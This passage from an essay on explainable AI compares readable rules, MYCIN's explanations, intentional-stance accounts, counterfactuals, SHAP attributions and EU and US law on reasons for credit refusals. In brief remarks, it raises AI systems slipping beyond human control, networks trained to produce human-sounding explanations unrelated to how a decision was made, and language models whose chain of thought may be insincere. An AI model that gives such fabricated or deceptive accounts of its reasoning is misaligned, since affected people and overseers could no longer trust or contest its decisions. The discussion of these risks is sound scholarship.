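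Hinton's argument combines two independent claims, that no short rule exists for tasks such as spotting pedestrians and that explanation is unnecessary where people can test performance. Other critics of rules also claim that even a true rule is not an explanation, but Hinton's argument does not depend on this.

Hinton has since compared designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution, in a 2023 exchange on CBS's *60 Minutes* that *It Has a Mind of its Own* reproduces. He said the algorithm produces complicated networks that are good at things, but nobody really understands exactly how they do them. In a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he warned that AI systems may soon be able to make decisions beyond human control. He did not withdraw his 2018 argument in either remark, but the warning makes its conclusion harder to accept,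 because someone who fears losing control of a system has reason to want to know more than how well it has performed so far.

### Skill without rules

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, defended Hinton's first premise half a century earlier. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the same example and adds that people are also bad at explaining what attracts them to a particular person.

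Polanyi's example of the bicycle, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is more instructive, because in that case there is a rule. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and riding in a curve brings her upright again. If she leans at an angle θ while riding at speed *v*, the curve that balances her has a radius *r* given by

1/*r* = *g* tan θ / *v*²

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, she needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it would not help anyone to ride, because nobody could work out the answer before falling off.

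The bicycle example supports Polanyi's view of skill but counts against Hinton's use of it. Cyclists couldn't state the rule, but physicists could find it. So our failure to say how we recognise pedestrians is only weak evidence that no short rule could recognise them. Programmers' decades of failed attempts to find one are better evidence. The example also shows that a rule can describe what someone does without guiding her, just as a surrogate can match a network's outputs without matching its steps.

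The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that people follow rules as beginners and stop relying on them as they gain skill. A learner driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. An experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the engine, usually without thinking about it. If asked for her rules, she may recite the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses, much like the made-up story that Hinton describes. However, the Dreyfuses relied heavily on what skilled action feels like, and a person's brain could follow rules that she never notices.

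Hinton's claim about short rules is false for the loan and arrest data, where short rules predicted about as well as anything else. For pedestrians, whether it holds depends on the terms the rule has to use. "Report a pedestrian if there is a person in the road" is short, but it is useless to a programmer who cannot define a person in terms of pixels. The programmers needed rules about pixels, and for those Hinton's claim is plausible. A rule about things that people recognise, such as heads, legs and painted crossings, might still describe much of what a network responds to, although something else would have to recognise those things.

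### Computations that happen to work

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram offers a reason why training would produce something that nobody can put into words. He studies systems much simpler than neural networks. One is a row of black or white cells that change colour in steps. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, according to one of two fixed rules. Each cell can use either rule at each step, and the arrangement of these choices serves the same role as a neural network's weights.

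Wolfram looked for an arrangement in which the pattern that grows from a single black cell survives for exactly 50 steps. His program changed one choice at random, kept the change unless it made the result worse, and repeated this many times. It found solutions easily, and different runs found different ones. A few were simple, but in most the cells behaved in complicated ways that happened to end at the right time.

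A person could solve the problem much more simply. One of the two rules keeps a lone black cell black forever, and the other turns it white. The person could use the first rule everywhere except once, applying the second rule to the black cell at the step when it should turn white. Wolfram notes that his program would not normally find a solution like this.

He concludes that training a network also picks out computations that happen to give the right results, rather than building anything we would recognise as a mechanism. He bases this on an idea he calls computational irreducibility, which is that many computations have no shortcut to the outcome, so the only way to learn it is to run every step. He allows for pockets where shortcuts exist, but says we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does.

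His example supports readable rules more than his conclusion does, because the task had a simple solution that the search missed. Rudin could reply that banks should deliberately search for readable solutions, as CORELS does. That is a good reply for the loan, but for the car nobody knows of a readable solution, or of a manageable list of candidates to search.

A small array of cells is also very different from a working vision network. Wolfram saw no mechanism when he looked at pictures of the computations, but someone who intervened on the parts might find one. *On AI "Black Boxes"* takes a milder view. It compares networks to other things that arise from human action without human design and predicts limits to how well anyone can explain them, but it still praises the search for their mechanisms.

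### The tetracycline rule

The claim that a true rule does not explain is more surprising, and the best-known evidence for it comes from MYCIN, a program that consisted largely of rules. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics, using if-then rules they had worked out with doctors. The program ran on these rules, so when it quoted one, the explanation was faithful to its steps as well as its outputs.

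Users could respond to MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. In one session, MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The first WHY produced a rule for working out whether the patient's immune system was suppressed. The second produced a rule for working out whether the patient had received steroids, and the third a rule that used this to infer which bacteria might be causing meningitis. Wallis and Shortliffe, who worked on explanation for such programs, say their earlier approach also consisted mainly of citing the rules involved in a decision.

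William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) describes how he and his colleagues expected the tutoring program, GUIDON, to be a routine application of MYCIN's explanations, and were surprised by how little those explanations could help a student. One rule told MYCIN not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey had been puzzling over it since 1975. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct.

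His report fills in the missing steps:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug builds up in growing bones → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change to the body → do not prescribe it

Anyone can follow the rule without knowing this, but someone who knows it can also tell when to break the rule. If a child had a dangerous infection that no other drug would cure, a doctor could decide to accept stained teeth. Clancey points out that experts can violate a rule in difficult cases because they can reason about its justification. MYCIN had no record of the justification, so it could only apply the rule or quote it.

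MYCIN's rules also left out some of the reasons for its behaviour. One rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it considered whether he was an alcoholic. The order reflected an assumption that children are unlikely to be alcoholics, which MYCIN did not state anywhere. Other behaviour had no medical reason. MYCIN often considered one hypothesis before another only because it tried its rules in numerical order.

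But the tetracycline rule and the child's age fully explain why MYCIN didn't recommend the drug for a six-year-old. They don't explain why a doctor shouldn't prescribe it. The example therefore shows that a rule can explain a system's output without justifying it. That is a weaker conclusion than the claim that rules don't explain, but it still matters to anyone who wants to contest a decision. With Rudin's lender, our applicant would likewise know which condition she met, but not why it should count against her.

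A rule learned from data may have no justification. Doctors helped write MYCIN's rules, so they were usually based on some medical knowledge, whereas a program like CORELS chooses rules because they fit the records. The pneumonia rule that would have sent asthma patients home was also chosen because it fit the records.

### How much explanation is enough

Not every rule needs the same kind of support. Clancey found that some of MYCIN's rules rested on definitions, some on the identifying properties of a class of organism, and some on plain facts, such as that a male patient is not pregnant. For these rules, it is enough to state the definition, property or fact. Causal rules need more explanation, and it is hard to know where to stop. The explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to describe the molecules involved, and would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds.

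Clancey answers that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to something they already accept. Most of us stop at the discoloured teeth because we already accept that black teeth are undesirable. A more general statement can therefore explain better than a more detailed one. One of MYCIN's rules was a table that converted the amount of protein in a patient's spinal fluid into degrees of belief in different kinds of meningitis. An expert put the idea much more simply, saying that below 40 he thought of a virus, and above 100 of bacteria, fungi or tuberculosis. His version rested on a still more general idea, that an infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates the production of protein. Although the table was human-readable, it took this general idea to make sense of it.

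Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, likewise define explainability by what the audience comes to understand, given their background knowledge. They use a distinction that Todd Kulesza and colleagues drew between functional and structural understanding. Knowing that flipping a switch turns on a light is functional understanding, which is enough to operate the light. Knowing that the switch closes a circuit, and that the current heats the filament, is structural understanding, which a person can apply to other circuits. A short rule about a model usually gives functional understanding, which may be enough for our applicant but not for the engineer.

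An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students long used the idea of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial infection. Biologists have discredited this account, but Clancey says it is still a useful memory aid. He also found that doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. This supports Hinton's view that people cannot explain much of what they do, but in an unexpected way, because these doctors knew the rule and lacked the reason for it.

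By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt that a rule has one objective justification. He thought that people could give any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that a good one should identify what was wrong with the previous version of the model. On this view, the tetracycline rule has no final explanation that MYCIN's builders could have stored. But they could still have stored the fact about children's teeth, which would have helped their students.

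### Lee's argument against rules and mechanisms alike

A natural response to Clancey would be to look beneath the rules for the process that produces an output. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this won't help with neural networks. In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, he takes a rational explanation to be one that starts from the facts of the case, proceeds by steps that each follow an accepted rule, and ends with the conclusion. This also describes an algorithm fairly well, except that an explanation has to be short, since people can follow a few dozen steps at most, and its rules have to be ones that society accepts.

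A network's output results from billions of arithmetic operations or more, so a list of them would be an algorithm but not an explanation. Lee imagines a bank that complies with a badly written transparency law by inviting each applicant to download a file of several gigabytes that records every operation behind her loan decision. The bank has hidden nothing, but the file doesn't help her judge whether the decision was justified. Following the philosopher John Searle, Lee compares this to explaining the war in Ukraine by the interactions of protons and electrons.

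Lee adds that people often don't decide by following steps either. He uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning to argue that neural networks are more like the fast kind. When someone decides intuitively, the only account of what happened in her brain might be that millions of neurons fired. The reasons she gives afterwards could be wrong, as psychologists have shown in experiments.

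From this he predicts that a law requiring explanations would backfire. Engineers could train one network to write an explanation for any decision, and a second to tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. Competing with the second would teach the first to write explanations that sound human, regardless of how the decision was made. A loan applicant who received one would find it harder to overturn her refusal than if she had received no explanation, and the bank might have little reason to prevent this. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) reports a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg distinguished cases where the provider and the user of an explanation both want it to be accurate from cases where their interests conflict. A company that has refused someone a loan belongs in the second group.

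Lee's warning about persuasive explanations is convincing, but his case against mechanisms is less so. He assumes that the only internal account of a network is a complete record of its arithmetic, yet his own talk contains a counterexample. Biologists have mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and he reports that they have identified groups of neurons with particular functions, such as switching from one action to the next. Engineers who built networks with a similar structure could train one to park a car using far fewer neurons than usual. An account of what such groups do is shorter than a list of neuron firings, and it describes what actually happens. Lee also cites the Harvard neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman, who concluded that a full map of a nervous system's connections would reveal almost nothing about why it works as it does. That is a good reason to expect less from a wiring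 diagram, but it doesn't show that experiments on the parts would fail.

His definition of an explanation also excludes some useful answers. "The network reported a pedestrian because of the painted crossing" is neither a chain of deductions nor a good reason for braking, but if it is true, the engineer knows what to fix.

### Testing instead of explaining

If explanations are hard to get and easy to fake, one option is to do without them. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to because they had good evidence that it worked. Medical theories about causes are often incomplete or mistaken, so London prefers careful tests of a system's accuracy and reliability to a plausible account of its reasoning.

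The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people usually want an interpretable system as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or preventing discrimination. If so, they should look for whatever would achieve that aim, which may not involve interpreting the system. A regulator who suspects the bank of racial discrimination could compare its decisions on applicants of different races with similar finances. Data Science Central's *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton* makes the related point, in Hinton's defence, that most western countries already have laws against discrimination.

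Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply to arguments like London's. They accept that explanations cannot replace clinical trials, but see no need to choose between them. They also think AI systems are better compared to X-ray machines than to drugs. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, and they have to know something about how it works, because it can fail in ways they need to control. AI systems can likewise become unreliable when the data change, rely on misleading correlations, or treat some groups of patients unfairly. And if doctors don't know how a treatment works, that may be a reason to find out, rather than to accept the same ignorance about AI.

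They also argue, more practically, that trials are slow and expensive, often fail, and may include patients unlike those doctors usually see. If developers can see that a model relies on something clinically implausible, they can reject it before testing it on patients. For example, a trial that let the pneumonia model decide whom to admit could have revealed its mistake about asthma, but only by harming patients.

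Cinà and colleagues also describe how a doctor might use an explanation of a single prediction. If a system's warning is based on a patient's weight and blood glucose, the doctor can consider whether these are good grounds for concern. She may distrust a reassuring prediction if the system treated a laboratory result she finds worrying as normal. This works less well for scans, because a highlighted kidney doesn't show whether the system responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues don't demand explanations for every system, and a program that only speeds up image reconstruction may not need any.

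Their article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often explanations improve doctors' decisions, but it does answer the claim that good performance makes explanation unnecessary in principle. Krishnan's argument holds up better, because she allows for any method that serves the purpose, and Cinà and colleagues mostly describe purposes that explanations might serve. But a direct test for discrimination, or any other fault, only works if someone has thought of that fault beforehand, and nobody in Pittsburgh had set out to test whether the model would send home patients with asthma.

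### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than people

Like Hinton, John Zerilli and colleagues compare AI with people. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), they argue that critics of opaque AI hold it to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. When a loan officer refuses someone, we accept an answer such as "she had missed two payments, and I thought she would miss more", without asking to see what happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should provide the same kind of explanation, and that regulators shouldn't insist on an account of a system's internal design. Unlike Hinton, they would keep explanations and only lower the standard.

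However, giving a reason can make a loan officer's later decisions more consistent, even if the reason was partly a rationalisation. If she tells one applicant that she refused him because of missed payments, then approves someone with the same record the next day, her colleagues can ask her why, and she may change her practice to fit what she said. Reasons given for a network's outputs may not have this effect. A program that attaches reasons to the outputs doesn't change the network, so the next applicant will get the same decision as they would have without the reasons.

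It may also be reasonable to hold a network to a higher standard than a loan officer because the standard is easier for a network to meet. The bank can rerun an application through the network with one figure changed, but a loan officer would remember the first version. A single network might also decide every application the bank receives, so a fault in it would affect many more people than one officer's prejudice would.

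In *AI and the end of reason*, Alexis Papazoglou is more concerned with what people lose when nobody can give them a reason. AI systems already help to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or bail. If the only answer is "Computer says no", those who are refused can't challenge the decision. Performance tests don't meet this objection, because a bank could prove that its network makes fewer mistakes than its loan officers did and an applicant still wouldn't know whether it had made a mistake about her.

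This is a strong argument that she is owed reasons, but it doesn't show that the reasons have to be rules, or that the network has any to give. Elanor Taylor, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that it has any. In passages that Stephen Downes quotes, she writes that asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as "a rational being", and she compares some of our reactions to machines to blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. Downes remarks that people don't work that way either. But even if Taylor is right about networks, the applicant can ask the bank. People there chose the model, the data and the threshold for refusal, and they can be expected to give reasons for those choices.

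## The case for reasons the affected person can use

Someone who asks a bank to explain a decision usually wants to use the explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, name three things she may want: to understand why the decision went against her, to contest it, and to learn what she could change to get a different result next time. They argue that the bank can help with all three without explaining the internal logic of its model. On this view, an explanation answers a particular person's question, and a good one serves her purpose in asking.

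This resembles the standard of Páez, who judges understanding by how successfully a person uses a system. But our applicant is subject to the bank's model rather than a user of it, so she may need to do different things with an explanation than the bank's engineers do.

### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, thought that most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He suspected that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation of it would help anyone else. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things in everyday life.

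He found that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, as van Fraassen and Peter Lipton had argued. Such questions can be easier to answer. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites Lipton's point that the explainer only has to understand the difference between the two cases, and may not know all the causes of either.

People also rarely expect to hear the complete cause of an event. They are good at picking one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, although cognitive biases affect their choice. They explain things in conversation, so they consider what they think the other person already believes. If the applicant knows that she missed a payment but thinks the bank has forgiven it, "you missed a payment" will not answer her question.

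Miller also finds that people are unsatisfied with a statistical generalisation as an explanation unless they are told what causes the generalisation itself. This is awkward for lenders, because a bank may know that people with short credit histories default more often without knowing why. It can still give the applicant a cause of the refusal, since the length of her credit history changed the model's output.

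Miller's review is good evidence about the form an explanation should take for people to follow it. It gives less support to the idea that an explanation is good because people accept it. Miller says that truth matters, and Clancey's medical students were happy with a story about bacteria eating glucose that biologists had discredited. A bank that picked one or two causes because they sounded natural would fit Miller's description of how people explain things, but it could easily pick the wrong causes.

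### Explaining a network by its beliefs and goals

If people are the model for good explanations, perhaps a bank should explain a network's decision the way it would explain a loan officer's, by saying what the officer believed and wanted. John Zerilli defends this idea in *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2020). He imagines a council that bans tall buildings. The council could publish scans of its members' brains from the run-up to the vote, but it would be much more useful to say that the members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities and believed the ban was necessary to do so.

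Zerilli borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that there are several ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One could calculate the flow of electrons through its circuits or work through its code, but it is far easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then ask what a sensible player would do. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance. Zerilli claims only that something in our interpretation of a network can play the role that beliefs play when we interpret a person, not that the network literally has beliefs.

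For a network that scores prisoners who are up for parole, the "beliefs" would include the facts fed into it and the generalisations it learned in training. Zerilli gives a crude example of a generalisation: if the seriousness of the offence is above 8 and the offender is over 21, the risk is high. Someone who knew this and a couple of similar generalisations about past offences and behaviour could predict that the network would rate a well-behaved 18-year-old with one offence of seriousness 7 as low risk. If one of the generalisations linked Hispanic heritage to crime, a prisoner could use it to challenge his score.

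He also cites a network that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell wolves from huskies. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. Describing this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf is enough for anyone to see that the network's answer was unjustified.

Zerilli thinks such an explanation is often good enough for judging whether a decision was justified, provided it is brief and predicts the system's outputs much better than chance. It doesn't have to match the network's internal steps. He supports this partly with the comparison between machines and people that he and his colleagues made in 2019.

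Zerilli writes the network's beliefs as if-then statements, so he keeps readable rules and drops only the requirement that the system execute them. He adds that these beliefs may hold only near a particular decision and may contradict beliefs that hold for the system as a whole. That makes them surrogates, and Rudin's objection applies, because the prisoner can't tell whether the rule gets his case wrong. Zerilli answers that predictions based on these explanations need only be as accurate as predictions based on the reasons people give. But he concedes that nobody may be able to measure how faithfully people's reasons reflect their motives, which makes this standard hard to apply.

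Zerilli and Rudin disagree most clearly about surrogates that cite race when the model itself uses only age and criminal history. Zerilli accepts that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the model's scores accurately. Its value to a prisoner depends on his complaint. He would lose if he claimed that the model took his race as an input, but he would have a real basis for claiming that it gives worse scores to people of his race. He needs to know which claim the explanation supports, and he can't learn that from a prediction of his score.

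Zerilli also assumes that networks are too simple to have deceptive motives, so we don't have to worry about their sincerity as we might with a judge. This is reasonable for a network that only outputs a risk score, although the company supplying the explanation may have motives of its own. It is riskier for a language model that writes out a chain of thought.

He makes exceptions that would cover our engineer. He says people need a deeper explanation when the brief one doesn't predict well, and when they have to repair or improve a system. In other cases, such as the one about asthma and pneumonia, people know the system's reason but can't see why it should count. In that example they may lack medical knowledge, which even a full account of the network wouldn't supply.

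### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues propose giving the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which is simpler than one based on beliefs and goals. For example, the model would have approved her if her debts had been £12,000. She can understand this without knowing how the model works internally.

For a loan, such a statement also largely answers the contrastive question of why the bank refused the applicant rather than approving her. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that contrastive and counterfactual explanations are hard to tell apart when there are only two possible outcomes, but distinct when there are several. If the bank also offered smaller loans, it would have to find out which outcome she had expected before answering that question.

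A computer finds a counterfactual by searching for the smallest change to the application that produces the desired output. If *x* is the original application, *f* the model and *y*′ the desired output, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered application *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalises *x*′ for missing the desired output, and the second penalises it for being far from the original. In practice the program finds the best *x*′ for one value of *λ*, then raises *λ* and tries again, until the output is close enough to *y*′. This is much like training, except that the search adjusts *x*′ instead of the model's weights. Wachter and colleagues found that any program capable of training the model seemed to do the search equally well.

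The answer depends heavily on the distance *d*. They suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values for feature *k* from the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change of £5,000 count for less when incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squares, favours solutions that change only a few features, which are easier to understand.

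They tested this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average grade. With plain squared distance, some answers were absurd, with grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance above, and with race restricted to the two values in the data, the answers made sense. For example, one black student would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 in the exam instead of 28.

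He can't act on the second half of that answer, but he can complain about it, because it shows that the network's prediction for him depended on race. Race may still have mattered even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only some of the things the output depends on. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical studies are a better way to find systematic bias.

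### One refusal explained in two ways

The other common way to explain a single output is to divide it among the features, so that each gets a share of the credit or blame. A simple lender shows how this differs from a counterfactual. It gives each applicant a score:

score = 2 × income (in £10,000s) − 3 × missed payments

and it approves anyone who scores at least 4. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 6 − 3 = 3, so the lender refuses her.

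She would have got the loan in two obvious counterfactuals. With an income of £35,000 she would have scored 7 − 3 = 4, and with no missed payment she would have scored 6.

To divide up her score, the lender could use Shapley values, which come from a branch of game theory about sharing out what a group achieves together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to models under the name SHAP. The share of feature *i* is

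*φ*ᵢ = sum over *S* of [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *f*(*S* and *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* stands for each subset that leaves out *i*, |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and *f*(*S*) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in *S*. In other words, we reveal the applicant's details one at a time, note how much each one moves the expected score, and average each detail's effect over every possible order.

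Suppose the lender's applicants have, on average, an income of £40,000 and half a missed payment. Before we know anything about our applicant, her expected score is 8 − 1.5 = 6.5. Revealing her income lowers it to 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, a change of −2. Revealing her missed payment then lowers it to 3, a change of −1.5. The changes would be the same in the other order, because this lender adds up the two features and we have assumed that they are unrelated among its applicants. So income gets −2 and missed payments get −1.5, which together take her from 6.5 to 3.

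The order in which we reveal the features would matter if they interacted. For example, a lender might deduct two points only from people with both a low income and a missed payment. If the baseline were someone with neither problem, whichever we revealed second would get the whole penalty, so each would get −1 on average across the two orders.

Both methods describe our applicant's refusal correctly, but a counterfactual shows what would have got her the loan, while an attribution shows what put her score below the average applicant's. Either can change without the other. If the lender raised its threshold to 5, she would need an income of £40,000 instead of £35,000, but the attributions would stay the same because they don't depend on the threshold. If richer people began to apply, her income would account for a larger share of the gap between her score and the average, even though she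 would need the same raise to get the loan.

This can mislead people. Suppose another applicant earns £40,000 and has missed two payments, so he scores 8 − 6 = 2. His income is exactly average, so its attribution is zero. He might conclude that his income had nothing to do with the refusal and that earning more wouldn't help. But on £50,000 he would score 4 and get the loan.

### Which counterfactual to give

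Wachter and colleagues face a difficulty, because a refusal usually has many counterfactuals. The refusal from our simple lender has two, and one from a model with dozens of features could have thousands. Some would be useless, such as being ten years older.

Their distance measure picks one, but somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose the median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and half a payment for missed payments. The raise to £35,000 is then a distance of 0.5 and removing the missed payment is a distance of 2, so the search would report the raise. If incomes were more alike, with a deviation of £2,000, the same raise would be a distance of 2.5 and the search would report the missed payment, even though neither the applicant nor the lender's formula had changed. If most applicants had missed no payments, the deviation for missed payments would be zero, and someone would have to choose another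 scale.

Wachter and colleagues reply that the closest counterfactual is often not the most helpful, and that a lender should offer several different ones, chosen based partly on what the person can change. This seems right, because the counterfactuals have different uses. The first gives the applicant something to aim for. She can't go back and make the payment she missed, but if she never missed one, the second shows her that her file contains an error.

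Offering an applicant several counterfactuals still leaves the lender to choose which ones to show. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints could offer three true counterfactuals about income and none about a missed payment. Letting the applicant propose changes and see the results would be better, although a lender might object that people would then learn how to game its model.

The formula is harder to use for advice about the future because it assumes that she can change one feature while everything else stays the same. Someone who gets a raise by changing jobs, for example, will also have spent less time in her current job, which a real model might count against her. Wachter and colleagues accept that their method ignores such connections, and say that a realistic counterfactual might have to combine a change in income with a change of career. They think this matters less when a person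 is checking her file for mistakes, since a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. So the method is more reliable for contesting a decision than for planning how to reverse it. Any plan also depends on the lender keeping the same model until she applies again.

Counterfactuals work even less well for the braking car. Changes to an image that a person can barely see can make a vision network give an entirely different answer. The closest image in which the car's network reports no pedestrian may look identical to the original, in which case the engineer would learn nothing useful from it. Wachter and colleagues say that more research is needed before anyone can rely on counterfactuals for images. The engineer's own experiment of editing out the painted crossing works because she chose a change that means something to her.

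### When attributions disagree

A different problem with attribution is that two methods can assign different shares of the same output to the input's features. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used to show that a classifier relied on the snow behind the wolves, runs the model on many small variations of an input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weight each variation gets in the fit depends on settings that LIME's designers chose by rule of thumb. Wachter and colleagues found that such simple local models could give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even when the model had only one feature.

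Lundberg and Lee have a strong reply. They prove that, among methods that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

- The numbers add up to the model's actual output.
- A missing feature gets zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number doesn't fall.

LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values, so it breaks the first condition, the third, or both.

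But the proof settles the matter only after someone has decided how to treat a feature whose value is unknown. In the worked example we assumed that income and missed payments were unrelated. Suppose instead that applicants on £30,000 have missed one payment on average, and that applicants who have missed one payment earn £38,000 on average. If we reveal our applicant's income first, her expected score falls from 6.5 to 3, because we then expect her to have missed a payment, and revealing that she did changes nothing. If we reveal the missed payment first, her expected score falls to 4.6, and revealing her income then lowers it to 3. Averaged over the two orders, the contributions are −2.55 for income and −0.95 for missed payments, instead of −2 and −1.5.

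Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the second way, but allow people to assume the features are independent to make the calculation easier. So two banks using the same model could give the same applicant different SHAP values. Neither bank would have made a mistake, but she would have no way of knowing why the numbers differed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) goes further, proving that attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and some baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. The result applies to reasonably flexible kinds of model, including neural networks, and to several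 practical tasks, including finding out what a person could change to get a different decision.

For example, suppose two models look only at income. Both give 6.5 points to someone on the average income and 3 points to our applicant, whose income is £30,000, so both attribute −3.5 to her income. In one model the score rises steadily between the two incomes, but in the other it dips just above £30,000 before it rises, so a small raise would lower her score. She can't use the attribution to decide whether a small raise would help, because it is the same for both models.

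*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls this result unsurprising, because nobody should expect a simple sum to capture a very complicated function. More worryingly, it shows that attribution to single features can fail even for extremely simple functions if some of the features are correlated. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. For example, a bank might report the effect of someone's whole repayment history rather than divide it among late payments, arrears and defaults.

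Attributions can still be correct despite these theorems. For our lender, which just adds up two features, −2 and −1.5 are exactly what the formula implies. But an applicant who sees only the numbers can't tell whether they came from such a simple model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question the explanation should answer, then running the model repeatedly to answer it. If the applicant wants to know what would get her the loan, the bank should try altered applications until one succeeds. This is a search for counterfactuals, so the impossibility results do little to weaken the case for usable reasons and mainly count against treating an attribution as advice.

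### What the law asks for

European and American law both give people a right to reasons in some cases, but neither requires those reasons to take the form of a rule.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered what such reasons must contain. A phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied also suggested that her credit was very good, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

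An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the company should give the woman the data it had used about her, the formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which people got the same value. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. When a machine alone makes the decision, this right exists mainly to let people give their point of view and contest the result. A company can't satisfy it just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. This would rule out the file of several gigabytes that Lee's imaginary bank offered applicants. The court's press release, *Automated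 credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, partly because the word appears only in its non-binding preamble. The court disagreed, finding the right in a provision that entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but its ruling was favorable to the kind of explanation they preferred.

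The word "actually" may matter, because a surrogate that predicts the company's scores, however clear, doesn't obviously describe the procedure the company applied. A short rule list would probably satisfy the court if the company really used it to decide. A counterfactual the company has checked on its own model is at least true of that model, but it might not be enough by itself, since it leaves out most of the procedure.

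Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a separate right to people seriously affected by decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that judge creditworthiness. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. Again, a bank could provide this without having a readable rule.

American law is more specific about loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a lender that refuses someone must give her the specific principal reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough. But the official commentary on the regulation says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

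The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. For our simple lender, these are the attributions we already worked out, −2 for income and −1.5 for missed payments, so income comes first. Or the lender can compare her with people who only just passed. If on average they earn £32,000 and have missed 0.8 payments, the differences are −0.4 for income and −0.6 for missed payments, so the missed payment comes first. She would not learn from either list that another £5,000 a year would have got her the loan.

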